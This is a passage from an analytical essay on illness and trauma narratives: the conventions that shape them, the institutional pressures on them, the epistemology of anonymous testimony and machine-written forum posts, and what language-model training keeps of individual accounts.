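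The three types also left out some accounts. Thirty years later, in *A Quieter Illness*, Frank added the "stillness narrative", in which the teller seeks no restitution and claims no quest, but the story is not chaotic either. The woman with the spinal injury, who wrote that most of her days were now ordinary, fits this type better than the original three. A reader who knew only the original three might have read her last paragraph as a triumph.

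### Battles, journeys and happy endings

Anne Hunsaker Hawkins, who taught humanities at a medical school, studied published accounts of illness, which she called pathographies. She found that they were uncommon before 1950 and rare before 1900, according to *Byōseki and pathography*. She argued that writers organize their experience of illness through myths. NYU's summary of her book, *Reconstructing Illness*, lists battle, journey, and death and rebirth, which she thought appear in many cultures and periods. It also lists "healthy-mindedness", a more recent myth that often sets patients against conventional medicine. Publishers Weekly's review of the book adds her claim that pathographies are replacing older stories of religious conversion.

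Hawkins asked whether a myth helps or hinders the patient, which is a separate question from whether it is accurate. Thinking of chemotherapy as a battle may help a woman get through it, even if it consists mostly of waiting rooms and nausea. The books then influence other patients. *Past, present and imaginary* quotes a description of them as "guidebooks" that shape what readers expect of an illness and its treatment. If ten thousand people write that cancer was a battle, their accounts are not ten thousand independent observations, because many of the writers had learned to call it a battle before they became ill.

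Ill people also face pressure to tell a story of triumph. Wasson, in *Before Narrative*, describes how "survivor" memoirs urge patients to fight, stay positive and obey their doctors, and how people treat refusal as a moral failure. Some writers still refuse. *Inscribed and expendable* reads *The Undying*, the poet Anne Boyer's book about her breast cancer, as an account of labor, healthcare and damage to the body that doesn't end in triumph. Such refusals also have precedents, since angry accounts were one of Hawkins's three groups of pathographies.

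The psychologist Dan McAdams found a similar pattern in accounts of whole lives. He and his students interviewed award-winning teachers and community volunteers around Chicago, whom they had chosen for their commitment to the next generation. Compared with less committed adults, these people more often told a story with five parts:

1. they had some advantage as children;
2. they saw other people suffer;
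3. they developed firm values;
4. good things followed the bad things that happened to them;
5. they meant to go on helping others.

In *Narrative Identity and the Redemptive Self*, McAdams (2022) recalls presenting his work on redemption stories in the Netherlands, where a woman in the front row told him that the stories sounded "so American". On the flight home he decided she was probably right. He came to see redemption as a master story of American society, which can displace other stories that might suit some people better.

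Americans also seem to like people who tell redemptive stories. In *Redemptive Stories and Those Who Tell Them are Preferred in the U.S*, McLean, Delker and colleagues (2020) had 1,872 US adults rate accounts of six kinds of trauma. Participants preferred accounts with a positive resolution to those that ended badly, and found the people who told them likable. The researchers also expected participants to think such accounts were more common, but found no support for this. People can apparently enjoy a hopeful ending without assuming it is the usual one, but a learner that estimated how trauma ends by counting the endings of stories would make that assumption.

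The American pattern may not hold elsewhere. Kara-Yakoubian (2025) reports in *Study explores how culture shapes the stories we tell about adversity* that Ariana Turner and colleagues found that the themes of stories about adversity, and how those themes relate to well-being, differ between cultures. Keeping only English pages, as the Olmo 3 team did, makes a model more likely to learn an American ending as the normal one for people everywhere.

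### What institutions ask for

Someone who needs something from an institution has less freedom in telling their story than the author of a memoir. Suppose a woman flees a husband who beat her and a village where she could not earn a living after the harvest failed. Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, she has to show a well-founded fear of persecution because of her race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. Because poverty is not one of these grounds, she has good reason to say little about the harvest at her asylum interview and much more about her husband and the police who would not protect her, even if hunger was what finally made her leave. She also has reason to sound certain about dates, since an official may compare her answers with those from an earlier interview and take a discrepancy for a lie.

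The man with multiple sclerosis faced a similar problem when he filled in his benefit claim. These forms have questions about tasks such as cooking, washing and walking, and payment is based on what the claimant can't do. He might have lost the money if he had mentioned that he walked to the shop on Tuesday, so he described a bad day. His form could be entirely accurate without mentioning that he sings in a choir.

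A victim statement also mostly describes harm, but for a different reason. Courts in England and Wales let a victim describe how a crime affected her, but judges are supposed to disregard her opinion of what the sentence should be. A woman who has recovered well, or who feels sorry for the man who attacked her, may not know what to put in her statement.

The writer of a **medical crowdfunding appeal** addresses strangers who can easily leave the page, so she has reason to describe a likable patient, name a sum, and suggest that the money would make him well. The appeal becomes a restitution narrative in which recovery depends on donations. An appeal is harder to write for a family that has given up on a cure and needs help with the rent.

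Stories told at recovery meetings follow a form too. Members of Alcoholics Anonymous, who help each other to stop drinking, tell their stories in three parts, according to the group's main book: what they used to be like, what happened, and what they are like now. A member who is drinking again has no suitable third part and may stop coming to meetings.

### Telling it to a doctor or an employer

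People also adapt their accounts for doctors and employers. In *The Labor of Storytelling* (October 2026), Goel, Mott and Ford interviewed 21 chronically ill adults in the United States for about 90 minutes each. Every participant brought a real situation in which they had been unsure how to explain their health to someone. The researchers use "narrative translation" to mean turning the lived experience of illness into a form that suits a particular audience.

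When participants explained their conditions to employers, their main concern was what to leave out. A man with chronic pancreatitis objected strongly when an AI system's draft for his workplace mentioned some of his medications. He thought the system should have foreseen how this could harm him. Another participant, deciding whether to tell a supervisor about her condition, went to Reddit to find out how others had explained theirs and what had happened afterwards.

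When people described their illness to a doctor, they could struggle to remember what to include. A woman with lupus and a muscle disease used ChatGPT to record her bad days. When a doctor asked how she had been, her first impulse was to say "fine", but her record might show that her blood pressure had been high for a week. Another woman would "blurt out everything" to an AI system, then use it to work out what was important and what she could leave out.

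The researchers also built a prototype that used Frank's types to get participants talking about how an AI system might retell their experiences. After a participant described an experience to a chatbot, the program wrote three versions modeled on restitution, chaos and quest, and listed what each left out and why. Participants often preferred to combine parts of several versions or keep their own words rather than choose one version, and one complained that AI writing lost "the tone, or the nuance, or the humor". The researchers used the types only to produce different versions, not to classify anyone's illness, so these reactions are not evidence for or against Frank's scheme.

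Participants still valued online communities, although some found them hostile or hard to search. The woman who kept the record said that hearing about an experience from a person "hits you differently" than being told by an AI system that many people have had it.

Twenty-one interviews can't show how common any of this is, and the researchers did not check the accounts against what had happened. But the examples show that people can leave out details that are important. The man wanted his medications left out of the draft because of his job, though they may have mattered a great deal to his daily life. Some new accounts will reflect an AI system's habits as well as the writer's. Goel and colleagues cite an experiment with 1,506 participants in which a language model's opinionated suggestions changed both what people wrote and the views they reported afterwards.

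### People who do not live in stories

The philosopher Galen Strawson, in *Against Narrativity*, rejects the popular ideas that people normally experience their lives as stories and that they need to do so to live well. He calls himself "Episodic" because he can remember an event, such as falling out of a boat, without any sense that the self he is now was there. He thinks that looking for a story in one's life usually hinders self-understanding, because each retelling brings "changes, smoothings, enhancements, shifts away from the facts". If he is right, the most polished accounts may be the least reliable, and a corpus may contain little from people who describe their lives clumsily and only when they have to.

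In *The Limits of Narrative*, Angela Woods (2011) applies this objection to the study of illness. Although she finds Strawson's division of people into two kinds too rigid, she criticizes Frank for making the hero's journey the ideal form of an illness story, as though it suited every culture and period. She also warns that researchers who treat storytelling as *the* way to express oneself assume that people have a rich private inner world and a drive to tell others about it. The writer and nurse Josephine Ensign (2011) makes a related criticism by deliberately writing a "quest illness narrative version" of her own life, which shows that she could have written other versions.

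Woods suggests Frank could reply that Strawson treats identity as private and overlooks listeners. People tell stories partly because others can follow them. The bus driver's friends would understand his restitution narrative at once, but the chaos version might leave them unsure whether he was getting better. Lukić (2024) likewise argues that Strawson limits the narrative view of the self without offering a valid alternative.

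Strawson himself accepts that people can tell stories about their past without "revision", his term for unconsciously falsifying it. Good journalists, for example, select and connect facts without distorting them. He also discusses John Dean, who testified at the Watergate hearings about his conversations with President Nixon. Tapes later showed that Dean was right about people's basic positions but wrong about exactly what they had said. In the same way, if the woman with the spinal injury has told the story of her consultant ten times, her version of his exact words may have changed, but she is probably still right that he spoke to her husband instead of her.

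This reply seems convincing about events but is weaker about endings, where tellers have to say what the whole experience meant and convention helps them most.

Some writing about suffering doesn't tell a story. Woods cites the psychiatrist Laurence Kirmayer, who argues that people can express suffering through metaphors without any larger plot. A man who replies to a woman's post with "it's like wearing wet jeans that are on fire" has described his pain without a beginning, a turning point or a lesson. Forums contain many such replies, so they may depend less on story conventions than memoirs do.

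### Mistaking the convention for the experience

Conventions can mislead a learner even when there is no selection bias. Suppose that 1,000 people have had dialysis and all of them write about it. 300 of them feel that they gained something from it and say so. Another 400 do not, but add a hopeful last line because such posts usually have one. A learner that took the endings literally would put the share of patients who gained something at 70 percent instead of 30 percent. Counting some groups' posts more heavily can correct for selection bias, but it would not fix this error, because the error is in what people wrote.

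A learner could also get the course of an illness wrong. If nearly every written account of chaos leads to a recovery or a lesson, chaos may seem like a stage people pass through. A bus driver who asks about his fourth month of dialysis might then hear that he will one day be grateful for it.

Other errors would affect moral judgments. A learner might infer from benefit claims that people with multiple sclerosis can do very little on any day, and then conclude that a claimant who sings in a choir is a fraud. It might infer from asylum interviews that real refugees leave only because of persecution, and then distrust a woman who also mentions hunger. In both cases it would accuse someone of lying because she had told different parts of the truth to different people.

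A language model does not have to make these mistakes. To predict text well, it has to learn which endings are typical of which kinds of document, and its corpus probably includes advice on filling in benefit forms and criticism of cancer memoirs. It could therefore learn that claimants describe their bad days, and why. It still could not determine how far a particular writer had departed from what happened, or whether anything had happened at all, because an invented memoir can follow the same conventions.

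Comparing kinds of text helps most when people in the same situation write several of them, such as a claim form, a forum post and a letter to a friend. It helps much less with people who are too overwhelmed to write. A model could learn from Frank's book that such people exist and why they are silent, and still have almost nothing in their own words about their daily lives.

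## Anonymous and unverifiable accounts as evidence

The woman with the spinal injury wrote under a screen name. Readers of her post cannot see her medical records or ask her consultant what he said, so they cannot check that she was ever injured. Most would probably believe her anyway, and philosophers disagree about when readers are entitled to believe an account they cannot check.

### Two views of testimony

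*Reductionists* hold that a hearer is justified in believing a speaker only if she has positive reasons to think the speaker reliable. Those reasons must ultimately come from something other than testimony, such as her own observations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* traces this view to David Hume, who thought people trust witnesses because they have found that witnesses' reports usually match the facts. *Non-reductionists* hold that a hearer may believe what she is told unless she has a reason to doubt it. Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid argued that if trust came from experience, it would grow with age, but that it is in fact strongest in childhood and is limited by experience.

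The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes difficult cases for both reductionists and non-reductionists about testimony. Reductionists struggle to explain why a traveler who asks a stranger the way to her hotel seems justified in believing the answer, although she knows almost nothing about him. In Jennifer Lackey's example, which is difficult for non-reductionists, aliens drop a notebook that seems to report, in English, that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. The person who finds it has no reason to doubt the report, but believing it seems irrational. Elizabeth Fricker makes a similar objection using the example of an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website.

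A reductionist could still believe the woman's post without knowing her name. Matheson (2004), in *Anonymity and Testimonial Warrant*, argues that reductionism requires a hearer to identify the speaker by her location, her patterns of behavior, the groups she belongs to, or a token of membership, such as a uniform or a password. A name matters only if it leads to one of these, and Matheson thinks quite minimal identification may often be enough. Someone who has read the woman's forum posts for a year knows much more about how she usually writes and whether her story has stayed the same than someone who reads one page found through a search engine.

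A non-reductionist can start by believing her, but this default has limits too. An older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies it mainly to matters that are easy for the speaker to know and that she has little motive to lie about, such as the time or the way to a gas station. The woman's report that her legs burn at night meets both conditions. A crowdfunding appeal fails the second because the writer stands to gain money, even if every word is true. Her claim that the consultant wronged her is a moral judgment rather than a simple report, so it raises the separate problem of moral deference.

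Matheson argues that the two sides agree that a hearer who knows speakers contradict each other must find out something about each of them before she can justifiably believe one. He adds that few interesting claims on the web go uncontradicted. First-person accounts are partly an exception. If a man writes that his pain stopped after six months and a woman writes that hers has not, both can be right. They contradict each other only if one of them generalizes and writes that the pain goes away. A reader who believes every post by default therefore learns what happened to each writer, but not how often it happens to people who never post.

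### What anonymity costs and what it buys

*Anonymous Assertions* (Goldberg, 2013) lists four kinds of information that hearers use to judge a claim: what they know about the speaker, how she makes the claim, what she claims, and the setting. When the speaker is anonymous, hearers may have little to go on except the claim itself. Anonymity also removes most of the pressure to be careful. A journalist who invents a story may lose her job, and a man who lies to his friends may lose their trust, but an anonymous writer risks very little. Since writers and readers both know this, Goldberg argues, an anonymous claim gives less assurance than usual that the speaker is in a position to know.

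Longer posts are easier to judge because readers can check whether the parts fit together. In her nine-hundred-word post, the woman mentions a five-month wait for a wheelchair and pain in legs where she otherwise feels nothing. Another person with a spinal injury could tell whether these details are plausible. A reader who knows nothing about such injuries has more to learn from the post but is less able to check it.

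Anonymity lets people write about things they are ashamed of. Frost-Arnold (2014), in *Trustworthiness and truth*, argues that holding internet users accountable for what they write can hinder both the spread of true beliefs and the detection of errors. A man who loses control of his bowels at work has good reason not to describe it under his own name, and so does a mother who wished, in the first month, that her disabled son had died. If they had to sign their posts, they would probably write nothing or something more flattering.

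Anonymous accounts matter particularly for moral knowledge, because people seldom sign accounts of wrongs they have committed. A care worker who shouted at a confused resident may be the only person who can explain how a tired, fairly kind person comes to do it. Her account is also more credible than most anonymous writing, because people usually lie to look better or to gain something, and her confession achieves neither. An anonymous post claiming that a supplement cured the writer's arthritis is much weaker evidence, because the writer may be selling it and would have had no reason to stay anonymous if it had worked.

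### Named authors who invented their stories

An account can be false even when it has a named author and a publisher. In 1995, Binjamin Wilkomirski published *Fragments*, a memoir of a Jewish childhood in Nazi concentration camps. It won several prizes before the journalist Daniel Ganzfried reported in 1998 that Wilkomirski had been born in Switzerland and had spent the war there. James Frey's *A Million Little Pieces* (2003), about his recovery from addiction, sold millions of copies. In 2006, the website The Smoking Gun compared it with police records and found that Frey had invented or exaggerated much of his criminal past, including a jail term of about three months that was really a few hours in custody.

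Investigators could expose both men because their names led to records, but nobody could have exposed an invented post by "wheels_82" this way. Famous hoaxes are therefore easier for a language model to handle, since its training text probably contains the exposures as well as extracts from the books, while an undiscovered forum hoax has no correction for it to learn from.

An invented account can still show a reader why something is wrong, but it isn't evidence of how often people suffer that wrong or how badly it hurts them. If someone made up the scene in which a consultant explains a woman's prognosis to her husband across her bed, a reader could still learn from it why this would be wrong, as they could from a novel. They could not learn that doctors do this, or that it still makes patients angry fourteen months later.

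### When ten thousand accounts count as ninety-nine

When a reader can't check individual posts, reading many of them can help, because mistakes that writers make independently tend to cancel out. This works much less well if the writers share some of their mistakes.

Suppose researchers estimate how long insurers take to approve a wheelchair by averaging the figures in *n* posts. Each figure is wrong by some amount, and these errors have variance σ² (the average squared error, if errors are zero on average). Many of the writers have read the same guide, which tells people to expect five months, and it has nudged their memories toward that figure. Call the correlation between any two writers' errors *r*. The sum of the errors then has *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *r*σ². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

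*σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n*

With *m* independent accounts, the variance would be σ² ÷ *m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent accounts that would be equally informative:

*m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)*

If *r* is 0.01, 10,000 accounts provide about as much evidence as 99 independent ones. A correlation of 0.01 is too weak for anyone to notice by comparing two posts. The table gives *m* for other values.

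| Number of accounts | r = 0.001 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91 | 50 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 91 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 909 | 99 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 999 | 100 | 10 |

However many accounts there are, *m* never exceeds 1 ÷ *r*, because the error that the writers share does not average out. The formula also assumes that the errors are zero on average, so it leaves out any error from a convention that pushes every writer the same way, such as ending on a hopeful line.

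Adding more sources therefore helps more than adding more accounts from the same source. Suppose that accounts within a forum have a correlation of 0.5, because members copy each other's habits, while accounts from different forums are independent. Ten thousand posts from one forum then carry about as much information as 2 independent accounts, while the same number spread evenly across a hundred forums carry about as much as 198.

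The correlation also varies within a single post. Another post that calls cancer a battle adds little evidence, because the phrase is a convention. If patients in several countries, writing on unrelated subjects, mention in passing that a doctor addressed their husband instead of them, each mention adds more, because no convention prompted it. Developers remove duplicate pages before training, which removes copied text but not the many accounts that follow the same template in different words.

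### Machine-written posts

Since late 2022, anyone has been able to produce a convincing account of an illness in seconds. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) looked for machine-written text posted between 2022 and 2024 in 51 popular subreddits, Reddit's topic forums. They used Fast-DetectGPT, a program that uses a small language model to measure how predictable a text is compared with alternative wordings. Machine-written text tends to be more predictable. Because short texts are hard to classify, they kept only texts of at least 250 tokens, which left 9.0 million comments and 2.1 million posts. They counted a text as machine-written only if the estimated probability was at least 99 percent.

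By this strict standard, little of the text overall was machine-written, though the share peaked at up to 9 percent in some communities in some months. The highest monthly figure for comments was 8.46 percent, in r/teenagers in February 2023. The figures for r/SuicideWatch and r/mentalhealth were minimal. Lowering the threshold to 95 percent doubled the overall estimate, so the totals are much less certain than the differences between communities. Those differences may also be partly wrong, because the detector flagged repetitive, unpunctuated comments in r/teenagers from before ChatGPT existed. La Cava and colleagues attribute these comments to earlier text generators, but teenagers can also write this way.

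The machine-written comments in support communities expressed more warmth and admiration than human ones, but contained less knowledge and fewer comparisons with the writer's own life. In r/relationship_advice, they still received significantly better scores than human comments in ten separate months. A developer who used votes to choose good posts could therefore end up with more machine-written text.

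In September 2026, Ibrahim and Zaki's *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* measured the change without classifying individual posts. It compared average detector scores between 2021–22 and 2024–25, using 274,411 posts in total. Twenty-nine of the communities offered personal support, including forums for bereaved people, abuse survivors and people in crisis, and another 24 gave practical advice. Hobby forums served as a comparison to cancel out any constant bias in the detector. To convert scores into shares of AI-written posts, the researchers had four language models write posts from the titles of 300 real ones and measured how much higher these scored than human writing.

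The share of machine-written posts rose by 2.1 to 3.4 percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby forums, and by 3.0 to 4.8 points more in the support communities, depending on which of the four models the researchers used for the conversion. These figures are relative, so they do not show what share of posts about grief or abuse were machine-written. They also depend on the assumption that the same kinds of people were writing in both periods. Average scores fell in every group, and fell furthest in the hobby forums.

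Ibrahim and Zaki found no clear extra rise in comments, but neither of their detectors could reliably recognize comments written by two of the four models, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5.2. The result makes it unsafe to assume that forums about painful subjects are still almost free of machine-written text, though it does not contradict the minimal figures for r/SuicideWatch, which came from comments in an earlier period.

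Newer measurements are higher. *r/ADHD* (2026), a study of how people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder manage their time, checked 100 posts from each year with Pangram, a commercial detector. It flagged none as AI-generated from 2020 to 2023, 6 from 2024 and 21 from 2025. Because the sample is small, the true share for 2025 could be anywhere from 14 to 30 percent. Pangram also collected data from volunteers who used its browser extension between April and June 2026. Of the Reddit posts these volunteers saw, 3 percent of those with 50 to 250 words and 13 percent of longer ones were fully AI-generated, according to The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long form AI slop*. In 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, Pangram's chief executive says these figures are probably underestimates, because people who install a detector tend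 to avoid such content.

Invented posts can be a small share of a forum but a large share of its accounts of a rare experience. Suppose a forum has 9,800 genuine posts and 200 invented ones. If 100 of the genuine posts describe a rare complication, and 100 of the invented posts also describe it because it makes a better story, then only 2 percent of all posts are invented, but half of the accounts of the complication are.

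A flagged post may still be true. Seven of the 21 posts from 2025 in *r/ADHD* were a mixture of human and machine writing, and someone who finds it hard to organize her thoughts may well ask a chatbot to tidy up a true account. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, explains that, on the usual philosophical view, only persons can testify, because a testifier must have intentions, be answerable for what she says, and be someone others can trust. By that standard, the woman who had her draft tidied is still testifying, while no one is testifying in an invented post about an illness that nobody had. Detectors cannot distinguish these two cases because they respond only to wording.

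Even true accounts are weaker evidence if the same few programs help write them. A chatbot may drop an odd detail or add a lesson, and it will tend to make the same changes for thousands of people. This raises *r*, so a million such accounts could be weaker evidence than a few thousand that people wrote alone.

The problem extends beyond Reddit. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24 percent of pages open to crawlers contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The estimate is based on 5.1 million web pages and corrects for the detectors' known errors. The share was 27.5 percent on the least connected sites, which include personal sites and small organizations, and 11.6 percent on the most central ones. Developers could avoid most of this text by using only pages from before 2022,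 but their models would then miss every account of newer treatments and benefit rules.

### Whether models learn which sources to trust

A careful reader would give less weight to an account that is probably invented or copied. Pretraining does not require a model to do this, since the model is trained to predict each text, true or false. But experiments have shown that models can learn to give more weight to some sources than to others.

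Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024) that a language model can learn which markers accompany useful information, and then learn more from new text that carries them. They gave famous people nonsense names and trained a model on statements about which name belonged to whom. Each statement carried one of two meaningless tags. Statements with the first tag agreed with questions and answers elsewhere in the training data, and statements with the second did not. The researchers then trained the model on new statements without matching questions and answers. Afterwards, it answered questions about the new names better if the statement had carried the first tag.

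Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found a related effect with invented biographies. When they mixed the biographies with a much larger amount of junk text, models stored far fewer of the biographical facts. Adding a source name to the useful documents recovered much of the loss, although nobody told the models that this source was better. The models learned the difference just because only the biographies recurred in training.

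Both experiments gave the models a clear label and a pattern that showed what the label meant. Forum posts seldom have either. If a woman posts that her legs burn at night, nothing else in the corpus confirms it, so a model can assess her post only by its style, its coherence and its agreement with other accounts. Style is a poor guide now that machines can imitate it. Relying on agreement favors claims that many people make, including those they copied from each other, and counts against unusual accounts that are true.

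Preparing the text for training also removes much of the information that a human reader would use. The program that extracts text from a web page may keep the post but drop the writer's screen name, the date she joined, and the links to her earlier posts. Developers often keep the web address in their records but leave it out of the training text. They then typically join documents end to end, with a marker between them, and cut the result into sequences of a few thousand tokens. A long discussion can end up in two sequences, so the model processes a story in one and the reply "you told us last year that you were a nurse" in another, with nothing to connect them.

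In Matheson's terms, the model lacks most of what would identify the writer, even by her behavior or group membership. A regular reader of the forum could meet a reductionist's standard for believing her post, but a model that receives the post without its context often could not. Developers could restore some of that context by placing the site, date and discussion title before each post. They could also link each writer's posts, which would help a model detect when a story changes. But linking the woman's posts would make her easier to identify, and she may have written frankly about her body and her marriage only because she thought she was anonymous.

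## What training keeps of individual accounts

Language models lose much of what sets one person apart from another, but not by averaging everyone's stories, as people often say. Pretraining doesn't reward averaging. Averaging would blend the post about the spinal injury with thousands of others into one typical account, and very little of the woman would survive, however much context developers had kept with her post.

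### What the training objective rewards

Suppose that a corpus contains a thousand posts beginning "My mother died on Sunday and I feel". In 600 of them the next word is "lost", in 300 it is "relieved", and in 100 it is "nothing". A model's loss on a post is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Its average loss over the thousand posts is:

*−(0.6 × log p(lost) + 0.3 × log p(relieved) + 0.1 × log p(nothing))*

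Pretraining aims to make this number as small as possible. With natural logarithms, a model that gives "lost" 98 percent and the other words 1 percent each has an average loss of 1.85. Giving each word a third reduces the loss to 1.10, and giving them 60, 30 and 10 percent reduces it to 0.90, the lowest possible. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) shows that the average loss equals a fixed amount plus a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, which is zero only when the two are identical. For any stretch of text that occurs in the corpus, the loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the whole distribution of continuations.

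A language model can give several continuations a probability at once, so it doesn't have to combine different accounts into an average. A program would learn the average if it had to predict a single number for how sad each writer was, on a scale from 0 to 10, and its loss was the square of its error. If the 600 writers who feel lost answer 9, the 300 who feel relieved answer 4, and the 100 who feel nothing answer 0, the best single prediction is the mean, 6.6, which matches none of their answers.

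The same is true of longer texts. The probability of a whole post is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. As *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) points out, a model with accurate probabilities for each token therefore has them for whole sequences. The model can keep what tends to follow "relieved" in these posts, such as years of getting up at night and then guilt, separate from what follows "lost".

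No real model reaches this minimum. Saunshi and colleagues attribute this to limited data, imperfect optimization and the limits of the models themselves. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) adds that matching the training distribution exactly would take a prohibitive amount of data. The result also covers only contexts that occur in the corpus. A bereaved user's three-paragraph message almost certainly does not, so the model has to extrapolate from similar texts, which very different people can write. To that extent, people who talk about averaging are right. Even a perfect model would match the posts rather than bereaved people themselves, so it would reproduce any effects of selection and story conventions on those posts.

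### From reactions to the outlook behind them

Inferring something about the writer helps a model predict how an account continues. Someone who blames herself for a late bus will probably explain a failed exam differently from someone who blames the traffic. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model trained only on such reactions also acquires the outlook that produced them.

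The researchers started from Beck's cognitive model, the basis of cognitive behavioral therapy, which holds that a core belief about oneself shapes a person's immediate thoughts, what she notices, how she explains events, and whether she tries. They used three negative beliefs (being worthless, unlovable or incapable) and their three opposites. For each belief, GPT-4o wrote roughly 343 brief first-person reactions to everyday situations. The situations were the same for all six beliefs, and words that named a belief appeared in at most 1.2 percent of the reactions. The researchers then fine-tuned ten open models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on one belief at a time.

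The test had 96 situations written by clinicians, each with six possible replies, one for each belief. A model's choice was the reply to which it gave the highest probability per token. The main results come from 60 situations at five levels that the training had not covered: general statements about oneself, rules for living, ways of coping, attention and memory, and explanations of events. Before training, the models chose each belief one time in six on average. After training, they chose the trained belief 14.4 to 23.9 percentage points more often at these levels, depending on the model.

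The trained belief made up 46 to 52 percent of the choices with the same tone. Chance would give 33 percent, as would a model that had only become gloomier or more cheerful, because it would have moved toward all three beliefs of that tone equally. The exception was training on "unlovable", which moved models further toward "worthless" than toward "unlovable". Clinicians who tried to match the replies to the beliefs also often confused those two.

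Neutral reactions to the same situations did not produce the shift. The researchers also trained models on only the sentences from which the belief was harder to infer. This training had a smaller effect overall, but the effect spread to the untrained levels in the same proportion, so the models did not depend on sentences that made the belief obvious.

The training also changed behavior on unrelated tasks. The "incapable" versions chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as the "capable" versions of the same models on factual questions that both could answer.

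In pretraining, a model processes accounts as text by many people rather than as its own replies in a conversation. The researchers did not reproduce this, but they presented the same sentences in three other ways: as the words of someone called Sam, as the model's record of its own thoughts, and as sample answers in a therapy worksheet. The table gives the shift, in percentage points, at the untrained levels.

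| Model | Own replies | Sam's thoughts | Thought record | Worksheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.0 | 16.5 | 13.8 | 11.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.2 | 15.6 | 12.8 | 11.6 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 18.9 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 11.6 |

With the other presentations, the effect was between half and four-fifths as large. Training on Sam's thoughts changed the models' judgments about Sam most, but it also changed their judgments about themselves and about Jordan, who did not appear in the training text.

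The experiment is good evidence that a model can infer people's outlook from their reactions, but much weaker evidence that models do this when pretrained on real accounts, because the researchers fine-tuned already pretrained models on generated text in which every reaction came from a single belief. Real people are less consistent. When 515 adults took a shorter version of the test, those who chose a negative belief at one level were hardly more likely to choose the same belief at another level than a different negative one. GPT-4o and the ten models had presumably also been trained on many books about cognitive therapy, so they may have learned some of the links between reactions and beliefs from therapists' descriptions of patients. Wu and colleagues use "belief" to mean a pattern of responses and do not claim that the models experience anything.

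When the researchers replaced some of the reactions with neutral ones, the result became less specific to the target belief, and even less so when the replacements reflected another belief. A corpus mixes the outlooks of millions of people, so a pretrained model has to use the surrounding text to keep them apart.

The models also learned something very general. To measure how much the situation itself contributed, the researchers subtracted the score each reply got after a neutral opening. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift fell to 6.1 points and was no longer specific to the trained belief. The model had mostly come to prefer certain kinds of reply, regardless of the situation. A real person, by contrast, may feel incapable at work but confident in her kitchen.

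### What a prompt leaves out

A model usually has only the prompt to indicate who is asking a question. Suppose that a quarter of the thousand people who posted about their mothers had cared for them for years, and that 75 percent of these carers felt relieved, compared with 15 percent of the others. Overall, 30 percent felt relieved (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.15). If a carer writes only that her mother died on Sunday, even an ideal model will treat relief as a minority reaction. If she adds that she had looked after her mother for eleven years, the probability of relief should rise from 30 to 75 percent. The model had already learned that carers are more likely to feel relieved, but the shorter message didn't indicate that she was a carer.

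A full enough description of a person should therefore lead a model to reproduce her particular reactions. Researchers who use models in place of survey participants rely on this when they give a model a "persona", a description of one person, and ask it to answer as she would. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) tested this approach on four public datasets, comparing the models with a baseline that ignores the person and predicts the average of other participants' answers to the same question. The baseline was more accurate in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on a 100-point scale. It had an advantage because it used real answers to the question, which most of the models had not seen. Still, if personas worked as intended, the models should easily beat a baseline that makes the same prediction for everyone.

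One of the datasets contained answers from 2,058 people, many of whom had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. The researchers used the repeated answers to divide people's differences from the average answer into three parts. Noise, meaning differences that did not last, made up 38.8 percent of the variance. People's general tendency to answer higher or lower than others made up 6.4 percent, and their stable reactions to particular questions made up 54.8 percent. GPT-4.1-mini recovered about a third of the general tendency but only a tenth of the reactions to particular questions, whereas people's own earlier answers recovered 58 percent of those reactions.

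Longer descriptions helped only a little. In another dataset, with 133 questions, GPT-4.1's predictions accounted for 0.10 percent of the variance in people's differences from the average when the persona was empty. The figure rose to 2.19 percent with demographic details and to 4.44 percent with a full record of each person's psychological measures, cognitive tests and economic preferences. The personas carried some information about individuals, because the figure fell to almost nothing when the researchers assigned each prediction to a different participant. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better than GPT-4.1. A simple regression reached 9.00 percent using the same records, though it had also learned from other participants' answers to each question. The records therefore probably contained more useful information than GPT-4.1 used.

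The kind of detail seems to matter more than the amount. In the survey with repeated questions, GPT-4.1-mini did far better on ten questions about policies than on 29 about other things, probably because the personas contained more information relevant to policy. A model may learn less about a widow's grief from a dozen facts about her age, job and personality than from one sentence about her marriage.

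Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on people's answers made the range of its predictions more realistic, but the model attributed the answers to the wrong people. Before fine-tuning, its answers to a typical question spread 63 percent as widely as people's did, and afterwards they spread 93 percent as widely. But the variance that the model recovered from people's reactions to particular questions fell from 4.31 to 1.71 percentage points.

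These were surveys with numbered scales, which are very different from accounts of grief or illness. Nearly all the models had also gone through post-training, which can itself reduce variety, so the results do not show how much variety pretraining had kept. They suggest a model that has learned how people's reactions vary may still be poor at working out who has which reaction.

### Rare accounts

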